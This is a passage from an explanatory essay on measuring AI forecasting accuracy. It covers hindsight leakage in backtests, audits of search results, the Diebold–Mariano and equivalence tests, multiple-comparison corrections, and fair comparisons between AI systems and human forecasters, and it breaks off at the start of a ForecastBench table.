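No forecaster predicts unemployment to within 0.03 points for over thirty years, so the results in the first column can only come from memory. Recall varies by model and by data series. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled unemployment and recent inflation precisely but missed many of the quarterly swings in growth. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested several models on 100 past events from the prediction market Kalshi and found that they recalled entertainment events best and political and weather events poorly. Leakage can therefore inflate scores much more on some topics than on others.

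Lopez-Lira and colleagues then tried to stop the model from using what it remembered. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. Growth did so in roughly half of the quarters. The model was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% of the time after. Beyond its real cutoff it was right only 40% of the time, but that figure is based on six quarters at most, too few to show much on their own.

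Hiding names and dates did not work reliably either. GPT-4o was given a transcript of the furniture company Ethan Allen presenting its results to investors, with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. It still identified the company, the quarter and the year.

They also argue, more fundamentally, that no result from the training period can settle whether a model can forecast. A correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong answer from a model told to forget could come from a lack of skill or from imitating a less informed forecaster. Finding no memory of an outcome doesn't rule it out, because a different prompt might reveal it. Researchers can still look for signs of memory. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a regression that tests whether a model's forecasts predict outcomes better when the model is more likely to recall what happened. If they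 do, memory is probably contributing, but finding no such difference doesn't prove that it isn't.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Many studies nevertheless rely on an instruction such as "use only information available before this date". In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models with 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 had resolved before every model's cutoff and 276 after. The models did much better on the older questions, as expected if they remembered the answers. Telling them to use nothing after 1 January 2023 closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

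Part of the gap could arise because the newer questions were harder. To check, the researchers took questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, with a Brier score of 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both. The comparison involves only two models, but difficulty cannot explain the difference in their scores, since both answered the same questions.

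Reading the models' reasoning usually doesn't reveal the problem. When asked to reason step by step and use only information from before the cutoff, models trained specifically for reasoning made no visible reference to later events in 98.8% of cases. Yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models, 0.097 compared with 0.067.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) designed a test that doesn't require knowing the outcomes. They give a model the same economic statistics twice, once with the real date and once with a date in 2030. Both times, they tell it to use no other information from after a cutoff three years before the real date. If the model follows this instruction, changing the date should not change its forecast. For example, the figures available in November 2008 showed growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and a Federal Reserve interest rate of 1%. Given the real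 date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession, but when the date was set to 2030, they emphasized inflation risks more and gave higher forecasts.

The researchers ran this test on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. The models forecast US interest rates, inflation and growth a year ahead, 100 times for each prompt. For every model and variable, the two sets of forecasts differed by more than chance could explain, even after a strict correction for testing 80 dates. The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

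A second version of the test moves the cutoff up to the real forecast date, as in an ordinary backtest, and all three models failed that too. This version also detects a problem other than leakage. For a date inside a model's training period, the training data include a great deal about the economy of the time, such as policy debates and news reports, that a forecaster could legitimately have used. The model will not have this background when it forecasts next year unless someone supplies it. A backtest can therefore overstate future accuracy even without leakage.

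A model might fail the test without leakage because it reacts to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by moving the cutoff to August 2025 and varying the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts mostly changed much less than in the main test. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, but large differences remained when the real and fake dates fell in the same month. Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, since information could leak into both forecasts equally. Eliseev and Seleznev also tested only three models, none of them a reasoning model.

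### Search results, question selection and borrowed forecasts

A model with no memory of the outcome can still find it through search. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that date filters can fail because publishers update pages without changing the date, and because old articles carry new sidebars and comments. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a date limit of 21 July 2024. The reply included the share price on 23 July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page.

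The order of search results can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, before the pandemic, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Each page may have been old, but the ranking reflected which pages people wanted after later events. A filter that removes articles containing later facts would miss this.

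Sometimes a forecaster can work out the answer to a question just from knowing that it has already resolved. Suppose someone had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which she would have reached in 2026. If a researcher uses that question in a 2025 backtest because it has already resolved, the answer must be no. Similarly, a question about whether something will happen by 2036 can only have resolved early if it happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that this problem affects at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set and at least 10% in another. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related fault, because newspapers report what happened far more than what didn't. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. The solution is to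 include only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Human forecasts on the web cause a different problem. Finding a market price from after the forecast date is leakage. An earlier price is legitimate information, but seeing it undermines a claim that the model matches human forecasters independently. For example, traders on the platform Manifold had been publishing odds and reasons since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model may have seen such forecasts in training even if the researcher blocks prediction markets from its search results.

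Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff would prevent it from recalling the outcomes if cutoff dates were exact. But developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and some training data may be newer. GPT-4o normally said that it had no record of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that the model could have guessed, since press reports in October had discussed a November visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody later adds news to its standing instructions, but using it leaves fewer past events to test on.

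### Simulated surveys of professional forecasters

These problems affect two attempts to replace a survey panel with a language model. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024), Hansen, Horton and colleagues collected the education, employers and job titles of real members of the US panel and told models to answer as those people. They also gave the models the economic data as it stood at the time of each survey and the panel's previous median forecasts. For output and unemployment, the simulated forecasts were more accurate than the human ones in 63 to 81% of surveys between 1990 and 2023.

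Nearly all of that period lies inside the models' training data, so the fact that they beat the human panel is weak evidence of skill. Other results in the paper are evidence against pure recall. Leaving out the panel's past median forecasts raised the average error for output by 53% to 757%, whereas leaving out the current economic data raised it by 8% to 37%. A model that was only recalling the outcomes would have gained little from the medians. But the models could have combined the medians with partial memory of the outcomes, and a small advantage from memory would be enough to win most comparisons. Hansen and colleagues also ran the simulation for 2024, after the training data ended, though that year had only four surveys.

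Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, did the same for the European Central Bank's survey on a larger scale. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of 2,368 invented economic experts and had it answer as each one in 50 quarterly rounds, producing 118,400 answers. Each prompt included the bank's latest press release and current economic figures. They compared the median answer with the human panel's median and used the first annual figure published after the end of the year as the outcome.

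Iadisernia and Camassa treated the 44 rounds from 2013 to 2023 as inside the training period, and the six from early 2024 to mid-2025 as outside it. Over the whole period, GPT-4o and the human panel were about equally accurate; the differences were statistically significant but small. The model remained competitive in the later rounds, though Iadisernia and Camassa report notable differences from the earlier period. This is better evidence than the US simulation offers for 1990 to 2023, because GPT-4o also did well where it could not have memorized the answers.

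The part of the test that is free of later information is still very small. The invented experts gave nearly identical answers, and 100 prompts with no description of an expert did just as well, so the number of answers adds almost no evidence. Under the paper's own rule for outcomes, 2024 was the only complete year after the cutoff when the paper appeared in November 2025. The version of GPT-4o it used dates from November 2024, so under the stricter release-date rule, only the two rounds from 2025 are certain to be free of later information.

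### The AIA Forecaster's backtest

Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster is a good test case because its developers took leakage seriously. They ran it in 2025 on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, and it got a Brier score of 0.1076. The median of the superforecasters, who had answered in July 2024, when hindsight was impossible, scored 0.1110. The difference was too small to rule out luck, and Alur and colleagues conclude that the two were indistinguishable.

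To look for leaks, the developers had a language model read the search results and flag any that contained later information. They then checked 502 results by hand and found 25 leaks. The model had flagged 16 of these and missed 9, and it had also flagged 65 clean results. The developers estimate that about 1.65% of all search results leaked, but their own sample suggests that this is too low. Of the 421 results the model had not flagged, 9 leaked (2.1%), and the rate among flagged results was much higher. If the sample was typical, the overall rate must have been above 2.1%.

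The effect on the score matters more. Without the final processing steps, the system scored 0.1159. Removing every flagged result raised this to 0.1161, and setting the forecast to 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. That increase of 0.0007 is about a fifth of the system's 0.0034 lead over the superforecasters, so the leaks that the judge could detect don't explain the result.

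The developers rejected one model's score because of serious leakage. On a separate set of prediction-market questions, OpenAI's open model OSS-120b appeared to beat every other model they tried, but the audit found leaks in 17% of its news searches, affecting 57% of the questions.

But the audit cannot rule out undetected leaks, and a single article may be enough to reveal an answer. It also covers only search results, not what the underlying model, OpenAI's o3, had memorised. The technical report gives o3's cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates precede the questions, but OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after many of them had resolved. Without search or market prices, the system scored 0.116 on the backtest's market questions and 0.361 on live ones in August 2025. This difference doesn't prove that o3 remembered answers, since the questions were different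 and the live ones probably depended more on recent news, but it is a reason to test memory as well as search.

Hindsight can also enter through the developers' choice of methods. They compared search services, supervisor designs and final adjustments on the same July 2024 questions, whose answers were already available. The final adjustment alone improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a gain nearly twice the system's lead over the superforecasters. To limit the risk of hindsight, the developers took the adjustment's strength from earlier research rather than fitting it to these questions. When they fitted it to an older set of questions, the score was 0.1104, almost level with the superforecasters. An audit of search results cannot detect the advantage of trying several methods and keeping the best one, which the superforecasters had no chance to do.

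### What a clean test costs

One remedy is to train models only on text from before a given date. Such a model cannot have memorised later outcomes, provided that the text is dated correctly. But each date requires a separate model, and according to Eliseev and Seleznev the existing ones are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading models. These smaller models' scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a leading model forecasts.

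Frozen archives preserve news articles and web pages as they stood on each date, just as Croushore and Stark's vintages preserve statistics. A researcher lets the system search only the archived copies. Paleka and colleagues suggest pairing such an archive with a simple keyword search or an old search model, so that later knowledge doesn't affect the ranking of results either. These searches work less well, which may make a good system look mediocre. An archive also can't remove what the model learned in training, so it suits only events after the model's release.

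Using only questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff can change the findings considerably. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about events on Manifold without letting them search. The leading commercial models were 35.8% more accurate than small ones on the original 208 questions, but only 8.9% more accurate on 94 questions that resolved after all the cutoffs (48 from the original set and 46 new ones). Some of that drop may be due to the lack of search rather than to models already knowing the answers, since even a very capable model has little information about recent events if it can't look them up.

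Only live questions rule out every form of leakage from the future, because their outcomes don't exist yet. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments use them, and *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does so for US economic indicators just before their release. The drawback is the wait, since forty quarterly growth figures take ten years to arrive. One-off questions accumulate faster, but the quickest to resolve aren't necessarily the most useful. Bridgewater's developers sampled 250 live markets a night for a week in August 2025, and 64 had closed by 26 August. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 on those and the market price 0.111, but with so few questions the difference could be luck. All 64 closed within days, so they also provide almost no evidence about forecasts made months ahead.

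## Telling a real difference in accuracy from luck

The AIA Forecaster beat the market price by an average of 0.011 on 64 live markets. Whether luck could produce such a gap depends on how much the difference varied from market to market. Suppose the differences had a standard deviation of 0.15. Two equally good forecasters would then typically finish about 0.019 apart on 64 independent markets (0.15 divided by the square root of 64), so a gap of 0.011 would not be unusual. Economists have a standard test based on this reasoning.

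### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a test of whether two forecasters are equally accurate. The researcher chooses a measure of loss, such as the squared error or the Brier score, and scores both forecasters on the same outcomes. Almost any measure will do, including one that penalizes forecasts more for being too high than for being too low. For each outcome t, the researcher subtracts forecaster B's loss from forecaster A's:

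d_t = L(e_A,t) − L(e_B,t)

A positive difference means that B did better on that outcome. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / (σ̂ / √T)

Here T is the number of outcomes, and σ̂² estimates the variance of the differences, allowing for correlation between them. If the forecasters are equally accurate and T is large, the statistic will fall outside ±1.96 by luck about 5% of the time.

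Scoring both forecasters on the same outcomes removes much of the noise. A surprise election result worsens both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared part. If each forecaster's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the correlation between them is 0.82, the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.15. A researcher who gave the two forecasters separate sets of questions would need between five and six times as many questions in each set to measure the difference as precisely.

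The differences are often linked over time because horizons overlap. An economist who forecasts inflation a year ahead every quarter makes the January and April forecasts with nine months of the future in common, and an energy shock in those months affects both errors. Ibisevic (2024), in *Diebold-Mariano Test Statistic*, notes how far this dependence should reach. If forecasts look h periods ahead and leave nothing predictable in their errors, the errors are correlated up to h − 1 periods apart and no further. The variance therefore includes the covariances up to that distance:

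σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ_{h−1})

γ₀ is the ordinary variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. In a short sample this sum can come out negative, which makes no sense for a variance. The version of the test from Aptech, a statistical software company, uses Newey–West weights, which avoid the problem by counting distant periods less.

Short samples also make the test too quick to find a difference. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997 that multiplies the statistic by

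√((T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T)

They also compare the result with Student's t distribution, which sets a higher bar than the normal distribution when T is small.

Suppose economists A and B forecast inflation two quarters ahead, and over ten quarters A's squared error minus B's is 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.0, −0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.3. The average difference is 0.3, in B's favor. The variance of the differences is 0.132 and the covariance between neighboring quarters is 0.044, so σ̂² is 0.132 + 2 × 0.044 = 0.22.

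| Method | Standard error | Statistic | Needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the quarters as independent | 0.115 | 2.61 | 1.96 |
| Allow for the overlap | 0.148 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| Add the small-sample correction | 0.175 | 1.72 | 2.26 |

A researcher who ignored the overlap would report that B was clearly more accurate. With both adjustments, the p-value is about 0.12, which means that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large between two equally accurate forecasters about 12% of the time.

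For short samples, Coroneo recommends a newer remedy called fixed-smoothing asymptotics. The usual theory treats the estimate σ̂ as the true value. Fixed smoothing allows for the error in that estimate, so stronger evidence is needed to show a real difference in accuracy. This matters for records as short as the Bank of England's.

### How many questions a contest needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of independent questions needed is

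n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and δ is the true gap. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If s is 0.15 and the true gap in Brier scores is 0.01, n is 7.84 × 225, or about 1,760. Halving the gap quadruples the number. With the same s, a researcher would need about 15,000 questions to confirm a lead of 0.0034, which was the AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters in a backtest with 498.

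Fewer questions are needed when the forecasters give similar answers. Dominus reports an interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market price that implies a standard deviation of only about 0.065. It is probably this low because the superforecasters could see an earlier market price. With that standard deviation, about 330 questions would be enough to detect a gap of 0.01.

These figures all assume that the questions are independent, but a single event often affects the answers to several of them. In 2024 Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox before the end of the year. Many answers would be yes if the virus spread, and most would be no if it remained contained. A forecaster who correctly judged how far it would spread would do well on most of the 15 questions because of that one judgment.

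Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of questions. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 1,760 questions provide about as much information as 480 independent ones. The chance of detecting a gap of 0.01 falls from 80% to about 31%, and raising it back to 80% would take about 6,500 questions. A researcher who overlooked the grouping would also calculate too small a standard error, and would conclude that one of two equally accurate forecasters was better about 31% of the time instead of 5%.

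ForecastBench has both kinds of dependence. Its dataset questions come from only five sources, one of which supplies share prices, so a stock market crash could decide many of them at once. According to Dominus, entrants also make up to eight forecasts on each dataset question, with overlapping horizons.

For its own contests, Metaculus proposed giving related questions less weight. Each question in a group of N logically related ones counts as log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions then count as 1.5 in total, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. A group of ten counts as 3.1, close to the 2.7 that a correlation of 0.3 implies. The choice of weights is partly subjective and can change rankings a good deal. On a leaderboard from September 2024, weighting moved one bot from 13th to 6th because it had lost heavily on three questions about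 geomagnetic storms. Another bot dropped from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

### The FutureEval contests

Metaculus has compared its bot and professional teams in six seasons. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, using natural logarithms. A negative score means the professionals did better. An average score of −20 means the bots gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened, using a geometric average across questions.

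| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Metaculus published the first five intervals. The last is a rough calculation from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for Summer 2026. A two-sided p-value of 0.935 means the score was about 0.08 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was about 3.2 points and the interval extends about six points either way. A standard error of 3.2 for Summer would also give almost the same p-value for the change since Spring as the 0.784 that Wilson reports, which supports this estimate.

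The intervals for the bots' scores in the first four seasons all include −15, and Metaculus points out that the bots' true level could have been −15 throughout, even though the scores appear to improve slightly and then decline. Luck is a very unlikely explanation for the 18.8-point jump between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026, which was about four times its standard error. Some of the jump may come from different questions or a different choice of bots. The team had nine bots in Q3 2024, one in Q4 2024 and ten in both 2026 seasons.

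The score changed by one point from Spring to Summer 2026, with a standard error of nearly four points, so the change is almost uninformative. The Summer score is closer to zero than the Spring score, but its interval is much wider, so it is weaker evidence that the two teams are close. A contest as noisy as Summer's would detect a true gap of five points only about a third of the time.

The published p-values also come from different kinds of test. For Spring, Metaculus reported 0.247 from a one-sided test of whether the professionals were better. Wilson's 0.935 for Summer comes from a two-sided test, which counts a gap in either direction. The two-sided figure for Spring would be about 0.49.

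A different test of the Spring results would have favored the professionals. They did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, and two equal teams would rarely split that unevenly (p is about 0.01, if the questions were independent). Counting wins this way is called a sign test, one of the exact tests for small samples in Diebold and Mariano's paper. The average scores were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The average suits a user who cares about the size of mistakes, but the choice of test can change the conclusion.

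Averages of logarithmic scores also depend heavily on a few extreme questions. In 2024 a bot gave a 1% chance to a song called "Rockstar" winning a music award. The song won, and the bot lost 383 points. The bot ranked 40th among the bots but first in the head-to-head comparison with professionals, which left out that question because the professionals had not answered it.

Since the t-test assumes a bell curve with no outliers, Metaculus checked it with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random sets from the real questions and recalculates the result. For the "Rockstar" bot, the t-test gave an interval of −14 to 28 and the bootstrap gave −8 to 20. For a bot with a weighted total of only five questions, the t-test gave −115 to 130 and the bootstrap gave −4 to 10, which is far too narrow for so little evidence. Metaculus chose the t-test because it was more cautious.

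### Testing for equality

People often take a failure to find a difference as evidence of equality. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains the Forecasting Research Institute's claim of parity as meaning that AI systems are "statistically indistinguishable" from skilled humans. But any two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable if they answer few enough questions. Under that definition, a company could make a finding of parity more likely by running a smaller contest. Metaculus, by contrast, warns readers not to confuse its Spring result with a tie.

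Anyone who claims that two forecasters are equally accurate should have to provide evidence, and an equivalence test requires it. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, the largest gap in accuracy that would make no practical difference. The test starts by assuming that the true gap is at least that large, and the researcher declares equivalence only if the data rule this out in both directions. In practice, the researcher checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

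With a margin of five points, the bots would have passed in Spring 2026, when their 90% interval was −4.3 to 1.8. They would have failed in Summer, when the interval was roughly −5.6 to 5.0, even though their score was closer to zero than in Spring. With a margin of three points, they would have failed both times. These are only illustrations, because a test proves little if its margin is chosen after the results are known.

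The margin should depend on what the forecasts are for. A firm that can buy thousands of AI forecasts for the price of one expert's may accept a loss of accuracy that a central bank would not. If a buyer only needs to know that the AI isn't much worse, a one-sided test is enough. Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a gap as large as the margin. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a margin of 0.01, two equally accurate forecasters would need about 1,930 independent questions for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test.

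Two forecasters can also differ by a statistically significant amount and still be equivalent in practice. On 100,000 independent questions, a gap of 0.002 in their Brier scores would be more than four standard errors from zero, but few users would notice it.

### Many entrants and one winner

The 5% level applies to a single comparison. If 527 entrants were all exactly as accurate as the market price, about 13 of them would appear significantly better by luck. Someone who wrote only about the best of the 13 would be reporting a small p-value that was due to luck.

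The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Dominus used on ForecastBench's 527 entries, limits the share of false findings among all those declared. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m values with 0.05 × k/m. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as a finding, along with every smaller one. Suppose 100 entrants have p-values of 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0014, 0.0035, 0.012 and then 95 values above 0.05. The first three values fall below their thresholds of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015. The fourth is above its threshold of 0.002, and no later value passes, so three entrants count as better than the baseline. Without correction, five would count. The older Bonferroni method uses a threshold of 0.0005 for every entrant and would accept only one.

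Economists who compare many forecasting models also use a test of whether the best one is really better than a baseline. Corradi and Swanson (2012), in *A Survey of Recent Advances in Forecast Accuracy Comparison Testing*, trace it to Halbert White's work in 2000. The researcher uses a bootstrap to simulate comparisons in which no model is really better than the baseline, and records the best model's lead over the baseline each time. To pass, the best model's actual lead has to be larger than most of the simulated ones. The simulation keeps all the models' results on each outcome together, so it also allows for models that make the same mistakes.

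Picking last year's most accurate economist runs into the same problem. Suppose the average errors of 50 economists differ because of skill, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and luck, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The year's winner will beat the panel average by about 0.7 points, but on average only a tenth of that lead, about 0.07 points, will be skill. A client who hires the winner should expect only that smaller lead in future forecasts. If the ranking covers ten years, much of the luck averages out. The winner's lead falls to about 0.3 points, but about half of it is skill.

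Bots at the top of a leaderboard have benefited from luck in the same way. In Spring 2026 the winner among 173 bots, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points against its rivals, with an interval of 15.2 to 22.6. If all the bots had been equally good and each had a standard error of about two points, the best would have scored about five points above average. GreeneiBot2's score was far too high to be luck alone, though luck probably contributed. It also averaged less than a point more than the runner-up, so it may not be the best bot.

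Metaculus reduces this problem in two ways. It ranks bots by total rather than average score, so a bot can't win with just a few lucky forecasts. It also uses separate questions to pick the team of bots that will face the professionals, so luck on those questions can't raise the team's score on the shared ones. In Q4 2024, for example, it selected the bots on 280 questions that the professionals did not answer. Most buyers could do the same by choosing a system on one set of questions and measuring it on another.

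### What to register before a contest

Metaculus published its method for the first contest in September 2024, explaining that once results are known, someone can usually find a way of scoring that supports the answer they prefer. By then the contest had been running for more than two months, and the post included interim results. Publishing the method before the first question opens would be stricter.

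The plan for a comparison should specify how the organizers will choose questions and group related ones, when both sides will forecast, and what information each may see. It should name the forecasters or the rule for selecting them, and give the exact version of any AI system. It should also specify how forecasts will be scored, what baseline will be used, and how canceled questions and missing answers will be handled. For example, ForecastBench fills in 50% for a missing forecast, which can greatly worsen an entrant's score on an easy question.

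The organizers should also name one main comparison and label the rest as exploratory. In Spring 2026 the bots lost to the professionals by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but beat them by 3.47 on numeric questions. A bot developer could have advertised the numeric result alone, though it came from only 21 questions.

The organizers should also register the date of the final analysis. If they test for a winner at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, they will declare a false winner about 14% of the time. They can test early if they plan for it and use a stricter threshold for each test.

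Finally, the registration should state the test, the equivalence margin and the number of questions that margin requires. Suppose Metaculus wanted to show that its bots were within three points of the professionals. If the two teams were in fact equal and scores varied as much as in Spring 2026, it would need about 310 independent questions for an 80% chance of success. If scores varied as much as in Summer, it would need nearly 1,000. At 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many could take more than three years, and the developers would have replaced the bots several times by then. To test the current bots, Metaculus would have to pay its professionals to answer many more questions in a single season.

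## Comparing AI systems with human forecasters

One forecaster may beat another because of greater skill, better information or a later forecast date. Since the 1990s, economists have been trying to separate these explanations for the well-documented lead that the Federal Reserve's staff once had over private forecasters of US inflation.

### The Federal Reserve's lead

The Fed keeps its staff forecasts secret for about five years, so private forecasters cannot use them at the time. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, asked how much it would have helped if they could. An earlier version of the study, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996), sets out the regression:

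y − P = α + β(F − P) + ε

Here y is actual inflation, P is a private forecast of it and F is the Fed staff's forecast for the same quarter. The left side is the private forecaster's error. If β is 0, the staff forecast would have been no use to the private forecaster. If β is 1, the private forecaster should have dropped P and adopted F. If β is between 0 and 1, the private forecaster should have combined the two. Suppose the private forecast is 3%, the staff forecast is 4% and α is zero. The best forecast is then 3.5% if β is 0.5, and 4% if β is 1.

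Romer and Romer compared staff forecasts made up to 1991 with the Blue Chip consensus, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and forecasts from the firm Data Resources. For quarters beyond the current one, β was typically between 1 and 1.5, so a client who had both forecasts should have ignored the private one. The result held without the early 1980s, when the staff foresaw a sharp fall in inflation that private forecasters missed.

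They then looked for explanations other than skill. To test whether timing explained the staff's advantage, they compared each private forecast with the staff's forecast from the month before, and the estimates barely changed. Early access to official statistics was also unlikely to explain it, because the Fed gets most figures only a few days before the public and the staff's forecasts were better even many quarters ahead.

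Knowledge of the Fed's plans was harder to rule out as an explanation. The Fed sets the interest rates that influence inflation, and its staff might have known where rates were going. Romer and Romer gave two reasons to doubt that this explained the staff's accuracy. Interest rates take at least three or four quarters to affect inflation, but the staff's forecasts were already more accurate one or two quarters ahead. And if the staff forecast high inflation because it knew of coming rate cuts, cuts should have followed its high forecasts. Rate increases tended to follow instead, although this evidence was only marginally significant. Romer and Romer concluded that the staff was probably just better at interpreting information, since the Fed spent far more on forecasting than any private firm.

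The Federal Reserve staff's lead over private forecasters shrank after 1991. D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, ran a similar regression on forecasts from 1992 to 2001. The staff still did better for the current quarter, but its inflation forecasts for a year ahead no longer added anything significant to the private consensus. The Fed had kept its large staff, so staff size could not fully explain the earlier lead. One possible explanation for the change is that the Fed began announcing its interest-rate decisions in 1994, and later explaining them, which gave outsiders much of what insiders knew about policy. Another is that a calmer economy left less for anyone to predict. The two forecasts together explained far less of the variation in inflation than before, and greater skill gives a forecaster little advantage when most of the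 remaining variation is noise.

Later studies agree about the decline. Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2023), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, found much weaker evidence of a Fed advantage in recent years. Their VoxEU article points out that the staff's advantage in forecasting short-term interest rates fell at the same time, as the Fed began publishing its expectations about its own decisions. For consumer prices, Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 staff forecasts from 1980 to 2019 with Blue Chip's. The mean squared errors were nearly equal, at 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for Blue Chip, but the staff did better in the earlier years and Blue Chip has generally done better since the early 2000s.

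Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2023), in *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage*, tried to measure how much of the Fed staff's lead came from knowing future policy. The staff's forecasts assume a particular path for interest rates. Guisinger and colleagues used futures prices to find the dates when investors expected the same path, and on those dates the staff seemed to have no informational advantage. They attribute 20 to 30% of the difference in mean squared error to knowledge of the Fed's own intentions, an estimate that took economists more than two decades to produce. That leaves most of the difference for other causes, including skill, so Romer and Romer were probably right in part.

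### What to hold equal

Comparisons between people and AI systems have the same problem, and some new ones. A fair test of skill would hold five things equal.

| Held equal | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Questions | One side may get easier ones |
| Forecast date | The later forecaster has seen more news |
| Information | One side may have a market price or paid data that the other lacks |
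| Chance to update | One side may revise daily while the other answers once |
| Number of forecasters averaged | Averaging cancels individual mistakes on one side only |

The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose that people's forecasts are unbiased, that each person's errors have a variance of σ², and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of N people's forecasts then has a mean squared error of

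σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If eight people each forecast with a root mean squared error of 1, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, the average of their forecasts has a mean squared error of 0.56. Its root mean squared error is therefore 0.75, a quarter lower than that of any one person. An AI system with a root mean squared error of 0.85 would be more accurate than each person but less accurate than their average.

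| Comparison | AI | People | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI run against one person | 0.85 | 1.00 | AI |
| One AI run against the average of eight people | 0.85 | 0.75 | People |
| Ten runs of the same AI (correlation 0.9) against eight people | 0.81 | 0.75 | People |
| Eight different AIs (correlation 0.5) against eight people | 0.64 | 0.75 | AI |

The AI's ability and the humans' ability are the same in all four rows, yet the first row could lead to the headline "AI beats human forecasters" and the second to "humans still ahead". The numbers are invented, but a researcher who compares one model with a consensus forecast is making the second row's comparison, because a consensus combines the forecasts of many people. Running the same model many times helps only a little, because its runs tend to repeat the same mistakes.

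A company choosing between an AI service and a panel of experts doesn't need a test of skill, so it should let each work as it normally would. If the AI can revise its forecasts every hour and the panel meets once a month, the more frequent revisions are an advantage to the company, even if they have nothing to do with judgment. Contest organizers should decide whether they are testing skill or usefulness in practice, because a result about one can be misleading about the other.

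### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Cassi AI's system led, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The table gives the published one-sided p-values, and the last column converts them into approximate distances behind the superforecasters. The conversion assumes that the institute tested whether the superforecasters were better and that the errors follow a bell curve.

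| System | p-value | Approximate gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
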